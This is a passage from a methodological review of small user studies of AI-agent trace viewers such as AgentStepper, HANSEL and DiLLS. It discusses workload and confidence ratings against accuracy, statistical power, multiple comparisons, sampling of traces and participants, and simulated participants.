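Schrum and colleagues also checked 110 papers that used Likert-type questionnaires and appeared at a leading human-robot interaction conference between 2016 and 2019. Only three used correctly designed scales and tested them properly.

Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that a paper that fails this standard can still be right in its conclusions, and that they have made some of the same mistakes themselves. The most common fault, found in over half of the papers, was failing to check or report the assumptions of a statistical test. This often makes little difference to the result. Two other faults are more worrying when interpreting a small study of an agent tool. About 18% of the papers measured something complex with fewer than four items, and about 21% ran tests that compare means on single items without considering whether the answers were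 skewed.

### Workload ratings

The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. Lower ratings are better on all six, so a low performance rating means that someone thinks they did well.

Hutter and Pradel asked for these ratings, except physical demand, after each of the three tasks in the AgentStepper study. The AgentStepper group reported a lower workload on every rating, including much lower frustration on average (2.4 against 5.4 out of 7), but only three of the 15 comparisons were statistically significant.

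Two of the three were on the comprehension task, where the AgentStepper group reported less effort and felt more successful, although their graded answers were hardly any better than the control group's. On the two bug-finding tasks, the AgentStepper group found far more bugs but did not feel significantly more successful. With five or six people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in how successful they felt. Even so, participants' ratings of their own performance were a poor substitute for grading their answers.

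Frustration also comes partly from failure. The control group found only two of 12 bugs, and people who search logs for 12 minutes without finding anything will be frustrated whatever the logs look like. Participants also learned which group they were in before they started, so those with log files may have realised they were missing out on the new tool.

In the AgentGUI study, Zhao and colleagues had each participant rate both interfaces. Participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration significantly lower with AgentGUI. They also answered faster and more accurately with it, so the ratings and performance measures support each other. The items were adapted from NASA-TLX, which is fine for comparing the two interfaces but makes the scores harder to compare with those from other studies.

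The DiLLS study also found a lower workload with the new tool than with the chronological log. Participants said that moving between levels of detail helped them remember the context. The status labels saved them effort, but such labels do so even when they are wrong.

A low effort rating can mean that people needed to do less work, or that they did less than they should have. In the HANSEL study, participants' typical effort rating on tasks they got right was 2.9 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.4 with the baseline. They completed 23 of 46 of these tasks without leaving HANSEL, but only 2 of 42 without leaving the baseline, where many participants repeated the agent's search in a separate browser. If they had skipped necessary checks with HANSEL, they should have missed more of the agent's errors. But when the agent's answer was wrong, 68% of their final answers were right with HANSEL and 61%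 with the baseline. The difference is only two answers out of 28, but there is no sign that they saved effort by being careless.

### Confidence without accuracy

Participants in the DiLLS study rated their confidence in the failures they had identified at an average of 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log (p < 0.05). With 12 participants, the reported standard deviation of 0.52 for DiLLS is only possible if six people answered 4 and six answered 5, so no one gave a neutral or lower rating when using DiLLS.

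Without an answer key, no one can tell whether this confidence was justified. Participants gave good reasons for it, such as being able to see which parts of the run they had already examined. But some said that the status labels helped them confirm their first guess. One person kept checking the plain log because they worried about missing something. If a tool removes that worry, people may stop checking too early.

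In the HANSEL study, average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7 (p < 0.001). Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, a difference of four answers out of 56 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Some participants accepted the agent's answer after checking that the agent had taken the expected steps, without examining whether those steps were correct.

It is more informative to compare confidence in right and wrong judgements. The third study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which tested the checklist interface, makes this possible:

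| Participant's judgement | Confidence, baseline | Confidence, new interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the baseline, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so a low rating was a useful reason to look again. With the new interface, this difference disappeared. These figures are imprecise, because the averages imply that participants accepted 11 wrong answers in each condition. But this kind of harm doesn't show up in average confidence across all judgements, which rose from 4.17 to 4.60 and looks like a modest success.

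### Why ratings and performance differ

Misleading subjective ratings have long been a problem in research on explainable AI. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned about them in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can depend heavily on how questions are worded and who answers them, which makes results hard to reproduce.

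One reason for the difference is that participants want to please the researcher. An anonymous questionnaire helps, as does having someone outside the project run the session. Researchers can also compare the ratings with what people did. *HANSEL* acknowledges that its ratings may have this bias, and it also analyses screen recordings. Participants used the evidence pages in all 56 HANSEL tasks, and in 54 they went there straight after reading the agent's answer, which makes their high ratings of that feature much easier to believe. The recordings also showed that eight people never used one of the two page layouts and two never used the other, so their opinions of the layout they hadn't used would be worth little.

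Another reason is fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A clear summary is pleasant to read, and readers can mistake that for understanding the trace. One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* accepted a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but a false account of a run can also make sense.

Novelty can raise ratings too. An animated timeline may be more enjoyable than a log for an hour, but irritating after a month of daily use. Researchers can't tell from a single session whether enthusiasm will last. Novelty can also make ratings worse, because an unfamiliar tool may seem like hard work at first and become easier with practice.

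### Why researchers should still collect ratings

Despite their criticism, Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to collect opinions, which help predict whether people will adopt a tool. Researchers can also use them to check whether confidence matches accuracy. This matters because someone with strong false beliefs about an agent may be worse off than someone who had no explanation.

If two tools help developers understand a trace equally well, but one leaves them exhausted, the other tool is better. Accuracy scores don't measure this difference in effort because study participants can compensate for a poor tool by working harder. They know that a researcher is watching and that their task is to get the answer right.

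People at work can stop checking traces, and several participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* said they would not make the same effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. A tool that reduces effort but doesn't improve accuracy in a study might therefore still improve accuracy at work, because people would check traces they would otherwise ignore. This is a plausible reason to take the effort ratings for HANSEL and AgentStepper seriously, although neither study tested it.

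Stated willingness to use a tool is weaker evidence than actual use. Several developers in the AgentLens study said they intended to use the tool in future and would consider building it into their own projects. Researchers could give these participants a copy and count how many open it again in the following month without a reminder.

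## What small samples can and cannot support

Most of the tool studies described so far had between 5 and 20 participants. Whether that is enough depends on what the researchers want to learn. Five people may be enough to find problems with an interface, but measuring how much time a tool saves usually takes more. Claiming that the result holds for developers in general also requires participants who are representative of developers, and a larger sample doesn't help if they aren't.

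### Finding problems with five people

A popular rule in usability testing is that five users are enough. Suppose a problem affects a share p of users. One user avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent users all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The usability researchers Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer analysed a set of projects in the early 1990s and found that a single participant revealed 31% of the usability problems on average. At that rate, five participants should reveal about 84% of them (1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84).

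This calculation assumes that all problems are equally common. Suppose half of them affect 52% of users and the other half affect 10%. The average is still 31%, but five people would reveal 97% of the common problems and only 41% of the rare ones, or 69% overall. A study needs 18 people to have an 85% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in ten. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) cites expert recommendations that range from about four people for think-aloud studies to about ten.

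The rule is reasonable for a study like InconLens, which collected feedback from five experts. A developer can learn something useful from one competent person who can't find a button, but very little from one person who is faster with a new tool, because that person might have been faster anyway. The formula gives the chance of seeing something at least once, whereas a comparison depends on the average difference between two systems and how much that difference varies from person to person.

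### How many people researchers recruit

Caine counted participants in the papers from the 2014 CHI conference, a leading venue for human-computer interaction research. Among the 560 studies that reported a sample size, the most common was 12 and the median was 18. A fifth had ten participants or fewer. In-person experiments averaged 17 people when everyone used every system and 26 when each person used only one. Studies of agent tools are therefore about as small as many others in the field.

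*Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) reports larger samples in more recent CHI papers. For papers published between 2019 and 2023, the median was 28.5 people for within-subjects designs and 50 for between-subjects designs. These medians cover only papers with usable effect sizes, so they are not directly comparable with Caine's.

Caine warns against choosing a sample size just because other researchers have used it. She also criticises the idea that a study becomes valid at a particular number of participants, since each additional person adds a little less information than the one before. Some people put that number at 30. MeasuringU's *Do Statistics Really Require 30 Participants?* explains that averages of 30 observations are close to normally distributed for most kinds of data, but that for many usability measures this happens with fewer.

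### What a p-value can show

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tool made no difference. With very few people, even the most extreme possible result may not be very improbable. In the exact sign-flip test used in the AgentGUI study, n people give 2ⁿ combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ. That minimum is 0.0625 for five people, 0.031 for six and 0.0078 for eight.

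A five-person comparison, such as the Graphectory Viewer study, therefore can't reach the conventional 0.05 level on this test, even if every participant does much better with the new tool.

A p-value at this minimum doesn't show how large the effect is. Zhao and colleagues reported p = 0.008 for AgentGUI on questions about time, and the value would have been the same if each participant had saved one second instead of an average of 59.

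### The smallest effect a study can detect

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. The table gives the smallest average difference that a t-test at the 0.05 level would detect with that power.

| People in total | Everyone uses both systems | The same, if individual savings have a standard deviation of 50 s | Each person uses one system |
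| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.16 | 58 s | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 44 s | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0.81 | 41 s | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 33 s | 1.3 |

The second column is in standard deviations of people's individual savings, and the last is in standard deviations of their scores. The two units are equal when the correlation between people's two results is 0.5.

A study with six people per group, such as the AgentStepper study, can reliably detect only effects of at least 1.8 standard deviations. With an effect of 1.8, about 96% of the people using the new tool would do better than the average person using the baseline.

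Ortloff and colleagues estimate that a medium within-subjects effect in CHI studies is about 0.52 standard deviations. If that figure describes the paired difference, a study needs 31 people to detect it with 80% power, and 12 people give only about 38% power. Caine reports that 17 people give 49% power "to find a large effect", but that is the power for an effect of 0.5, which is usually called medium. For an effect of 0.8, the usual definition of large, 17 people give about 87% power.

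User studies in other fields also often lack statistical power. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) estimated the highest power each study could have achieved by using all its participants in one simple comparison. About half of the studies could have reached 80% power for medium effects, and almost none could have for small effects.

Few researchers at CHI seem to calculate statistical power in advance. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers used a power analysis. One reason is that the calculation requires guessing the size of the effect before anyone has measured it. The medical article *Sample size calculations* argues that these guesses are often so uncertain that norms from large numbers of past studies would work better. Such norms could work poorly for agent tools, because there are few past studies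 and they may all have been too small. A better starting point is the smallest time saving that would persuade a developer to switch tools. If that is 30 seconds per question, a study that can only detect savings of 58 seconds or more is likely to miss a useful tool.

Planning the sample size also makes a non-significant result easier to interpret. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) calculated that detecting a weak preference among versions of a chatbot would take 37 people in one group and 30 in the other, and recruited 50 for each. The participants showed no strong, consistent preferences. The paper could reasonably conclude that any differences were probably subtle, whereas a study with eight people could not have supported that conclusion.

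### Why significant results are often too large

Significant results from low-powered studies also tend to overestimate the effect. Suppose a tool saves 20 seconds per question on average, and individual savings have a standard deviation of 50 seconds. In a study of 12 people with that spread, the average saving must be at least 32 seconds to reach p < 0.05, so a study that measured the true saving of 20 seconds would not find a significant effect.

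If many teams ran this study, about a quarter would get a significant result in favour of the tool, and those teams would estimate, on average, that it saves about 37 seconds. If only those teams published, readers would think that the tool saves nearly twice as much time as it does. Selecting the significant results produces this error even if no team does anything wrong.

Ortloff and colleagues found that papers with smaller samples tended to report larger effects, with correlations of −0.24 for within-subjects designs and −0.29 for between-subjects designs. Selective publication could produce this pattern, as could reporting effect sizes only for significant results. It could also arise without bias if researchers recruit fewer people when they expect a large effect. Either way, the benefit found in a small, significant study is likely to shrink when someone repeats it.

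### The AgentStepper study

Hutter and Pradel used questionnaires about technical background to divide 12 people into two groups of six. Each group had three bachelor's or master's students and three PhD candidates, and each included two people who knew nothing about agents based on language models. Matching the groups this way is sensible with so few people, but the researchers don't report any random assignment, which standard tests assume. They could have formed six pairs of people with similar backgrounds and tossed a coin to split each pair between the groups.

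For the comprehension task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about one trace. In the trace, SWE-Agent had to add income tracking to a personal finance program. It created the new files, then got stuck repeating the same edit to an existing one. Some questions were about the whole run, and others were about details such as which software packages the agent had installed.

Participants also had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs. One was the bug that kept RepairAgent's edits from reaching the code. The other kept ExecutionAgent from connecting to the isolated environment where it was supposed to run its tests. Hutter and Pradel excluded one AgentStepper user from both bug tasks because they had worked with the two agents before.

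| Task | AgentStepper | Conventional tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension, median score | 67% | 64% |
| RepairAgent bug found | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| ExecutionAgent bug found | 3 of 5 | 1 of 6 |

The comprehension scores varied widely within both groups, and people who knew more about agents generally did better. Chance could easily produce a difference of three points. The study is also too small to rule out a useful improvement.

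On the bug tasks, AgentStepper users succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the control group in 2 of 12. The published counts don't support the paper's claim that the difference is significant for both tasks. The paper used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups, but the standard form of that test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for each bug.

Fisher's exact test suits such small counts. Four of the 11 people found the bug. If the tool made no difference, all 330 possible sets of four people would be equally likely. In 65 of these sets, at least three of the four people come from the AgentStepper group. In another 15, none do, and a two-sided test includes these because that outcome is less likely than the observed one. The p-value is (65 + 15)/330 = 0.24.

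Pooling the two tasks gives p = 0.07 with Fisher's test and 0.04 with Mann-Whitney, so pooling may explain the claim of significance. But a pooled test treats 11 people as 22, and each person's two results are not independent, because someone who is good at debugging is more likely to succeed at both tasks.

One way to count each person once is to score them by the number of bugs they found (0, 1 or 2) and shuffle those scores between the groups. The paper reports that different people found the two bugs, but not how many AgentStepper users found both. Assuming the control group's two successes came from different people, p is about 0.05 if one AgentStepper user found both bugs and 0.12 if two did.

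AgentStepper's users did better than users of conventional tools on both bugs, by 43 percentage points on each. There is a good explanation for the RepairAgent result, since AgentStepper showed users that the code had not changed. But a 95% confidence interval for the difference on one bug task runs from 11 points in favour of conventional tools to 75 points in favour of AgentStepper. A large benefit and a small one are both quite plausible, and the study can't rule out that there is no benefit.

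### Fifteen comparisons at once

Three of Hutter and Pradel's 15 workload comparisons were significant. If AgentStepper had no effect on workload and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. The real chance of three or more is probably higher because the ratings are related. Someone who is frustrated is also likely to report more effort, so false positives tend to occur together.

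The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/15 = 0.0033. With six people per group, an exact Mann-Whitney test can reach this level only if everyone in one group gives a lower rating than everyone in the other. With groups of five and six, as in the bug tasks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0043, so the difference in frustration on the RepairAgent task could not have remained significant after this correction.

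The AgentStepper group's average workload was lower on all 15 comparisons, but these aren't 15 independent pieces of evidence, because the same few people gave all the ratings. If the control group happened to include harsher raters, that alone could have pushed every comparison in the same direction. Deciding before the study to average each person's ratings into one workload score would have left a single test.

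AgentGUI's result for questions about time survives a Bonferroni correction for the five question types, because 0.0078 is below 0.01. The result for questions about files, with p = 0.023, does not. If the correction also covered accuracy on each question type, there would be ten tests and the threshold would be 0.005, which no result from eight people could meet. Small studies should therefore have one main measure and present the rest as exploratory.

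### Traces are a sample too

The traces in a study are a sample, just as the participants are, because developers will use the trace viewer on new traces. The sample of traces is usually smaller than the sample of participants. AgentStepper used three traces, AgentGUI and DiLLS used four each, and VibeTrace used ten.

An unusual trace can affect the result as much as an unusual participant. AgentStepper's advantage on the RepairAgent bug depended on a tool call that falsely reported success. Many other bugs leave a clear error message in the log, and AgentStepper might not help much with those. Testing 100 more people on the same trace would give a more precise estimate of how much AgentStepper helps with that bug, but wouldn't show whether it helps with others.

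Suppose the benefit of a tool varies between people with a standard deviation of 50 seconds, and between traces with a standard deviation of 30. With n people and m traces, and ignoring other noise, the standard error of the average saving is

√(50²/n + 30²/m)

| People | Traces | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 | 20.8 s |
| 100 | 4 | 15.8 s |
| 12 | 16 | 16.3 s |

Going from four traces to 16 improves precision almost as much as adding 88 people. With four traces, the standard error can't fall below 15 seconds, no matter how many people take part. No participant has to read all 16 traces, because researchers can give different traces to different people.

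The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 about experiments on language, where researchers tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny later applied it to social psychology. The usual solution is a mixed model with crossed random effects:

time = a + b × tool + person + trace + (person × tool) + (trace × tool) + error

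The "person" and "trace" terms account for slow readers and difficult traces. The terms in brackets let the tool's effect vary between people and between traces. The effects are crossed because each person reads several traces and several people read each trace. A test that averages each person's results and then compares people ignores the variation between traces, so its result can seem more certain than it is when applied to new traces.

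A model can't estimate the variation between traces well from three or four traces. In that case, researchers should report the result for each trace and limit their conclusions. They could also repeat the sign-flip test with traces as the unit. With four traces, the p-value can't fall below 2/2⁴ = 0.125, even if the tool is faster on all of them. With VibeTrace's ten traces, it could be as low as 0.002. Yan and colleagues tested the difference only across people, but they also published accuracy and time for each trace, so readers can check whether a few traces produced the result.

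The traces should also come from different agents, language models and tasks. AgentGUI's four traces came from one agent running on one language model and covered two tasks. A fifth run of the same agent on one of these tasks would add less than a run of a different agent on a new task.

### Students and practitioners

Students are easy for university researchers to recruit, and they were the most common participants in the 67 software engineering experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed. The two largest experiments had 144 and 124 participants, all of them students. A reader can't judge from the sample size alone how well a result applies to working developers.

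Students may be slower than professionals, but they are slower with both systems, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. Using students becomes a problem when experience changes how much the tool helps. A professional who has searched logs for years may gain little from a viewer that helps a student a lot. Or the professional may gain more than the student, because they may already know what to look for and need only a quicker way to find it.

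Hutter and Pradel suggest that participants who were familiar with agents benefited from AgentStepper at least as much as the others. That comparison relies on three people with moderate or advanced knowledge in one group and two in the other, which is too few to establish this.

If practitioners are scarce, researchers could ask a few of them to use only the baseline. If the practitioners read the plain log at about the same speed as the students and make similar mistakes, the students' baseline results are probably realistic. If the practitioners are twice as fast, the students' time savings probably don't apply to them.

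Participants can be unrepresentative in other ways. Linxen (2021) found that 73% of the findings in CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 came from samples in Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population. Language could matter for a trace viewer, because agent logs are often in English and someone who reads English slowly may save more time with one-sentence summaries than a native speaker does. A study that recruited only native speakers would miss this difference, however large its sample.

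### Ways to learn more from few people

**More questions per person** reduce the noise in each person's average. Suppose the time a tool saves has a standard deviation of 30 seconds between people, and 120 seconds between pairs of questions answered by the same person. With 12 people, the standard error of the average saving is 17.7 seconds with five questions per system and 11.6 seconds with 20. More questions can't bring it below 8.7 seconds, because the 12 people may not be typical. New questions about new traces are best, because they also reduce the uncertainty from testing only a sample of traces.

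Larger samples are easier to recruit online. In Caine's survey, the median sample was 77 for remote studies and 15 for in-person ones. VibeTrace's online questionnaire worked well because each question took only a minute or two. But researchers can't easily check whether online participants are paying attention, and some may paste a trace into a chatbot. Even online, it will be hard to recruit enough experienced developers for an hour-long study.

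**Preregistration** means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. For a tool study, the plan should name the main measure, the sample size, the statistical test and the rules for excluding answers. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers will be able to tell which tests were planned. Preregistration doesn't increase a study's statistical power or fix a bad comparison.

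**Confidence intervals** show how uncertain a result is, as the one for the AgentStepper bug task does, and are much more informative than "significant" or "not significant". But an interval from a single set of traces doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the result would hold for other traces.

Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, which describes which values were plausible before the data were collected. For one AgentStepper bug task, a prior under which all success rates are equally likely gives a 91% probability that people find the bug more often with AgentStepper than without it. A prior that makes rates near 0% and 100% less likely gives 88%. Developers want to know this probability, but it depends on the prior and on the assumption that the two groups were comparable.

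Bayesian analyses still need enough data. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) examined how people work with artificial agents that communicate in different ways. It used simulations to estimate power, defined as how often a study would clearly support the hypothesis, with the whole 95% interval above the range of effects too small to matter. With 25 people, power was 41%. For a larger effect on how efficient people found the interaction, it was 90%, so the same kind of small study can be adequate for one measure and weak for another.

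Replication is the best remedy for small samples, although it rarely appeals to a tool's developers. Caine argues that small studies especially need it. With 80% power, one study of 12 people could detect an effect of 0.89 standard deviations, while three similar studies combined could detect an effect of 0.48. If each team chose its own traces, the combined result would also apply to a wider range of traces. Developers can help by publishing their traces, questions, marking scheme and individual results, and replicators should publish whatever they find.

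### Language models as simulated participants

When participants are scarce, researchers can have a language model play the role of a developer and produce a thousand answers overnight at little cost. However, the number of answers overstates the effective sample size, because runs of the same model tend to share the same misreadings. If answers from n runs have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as answers from n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent readers. With ρ = 0.5, 100 runs are equivalent to about two independent readers. Giving each run a different age and job title does not guarantee that the runs make different mistakes.

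A model that simulates a participant reads a trace differently from a person. It can take in thousands of lines without scrolling, so it may not need a display that helps people navigate. Its frustration rating is a prediction of what a person would write, not a report from someone who spent 12 minutes searching a log. If a similar model wrote the tool's summaries, the simulated participant may also accept errors that a person would notice.

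Simulated participants are more useful in a pilot. Researchers can give a model each question 20 times, and if it keeps switching between two answers, they should check whether both are defensible. They can also use the model to find questions that can be answered without the trace. To justify using simulations as evidence, researchers would have to show that the simulations predict people's results on new tools and traces. Published studies are a poor test because the model may have seen the results in its training data.

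### When a small study is enough

Caine points out that reviewers sometimes reject a paper for having too few participants when their real objection is something else. Research on a new technology often has to start with a few people, and early work may reveal obvious problems before anyone pays for a large study.

A few experts can also be more informative than many beginners. Few people have debugged teams of agents professionally, but those who have can often tell within an hour that a viewer leaves out information they need, which a hundred students who have never debugged an agent might not notice. Ten expert interviews can show which tasks a later study should measure, but they can't show that a tool saves people 40% of their time.

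A small sample sometimes covers much of the population. Suppose a company only needs to know whether a viewer helps its own 20 people who debug a certain agent. If 10 of them test it, the standard error for the company's average is about 27% lower than the usual formula gives, because half of the population has taken part.

Small studies can also show that something can happen, as when a DiLLS user caught a wrong progress label. A developer can fix that fault, or add a warning, without knowing what share of users would have spotted it.
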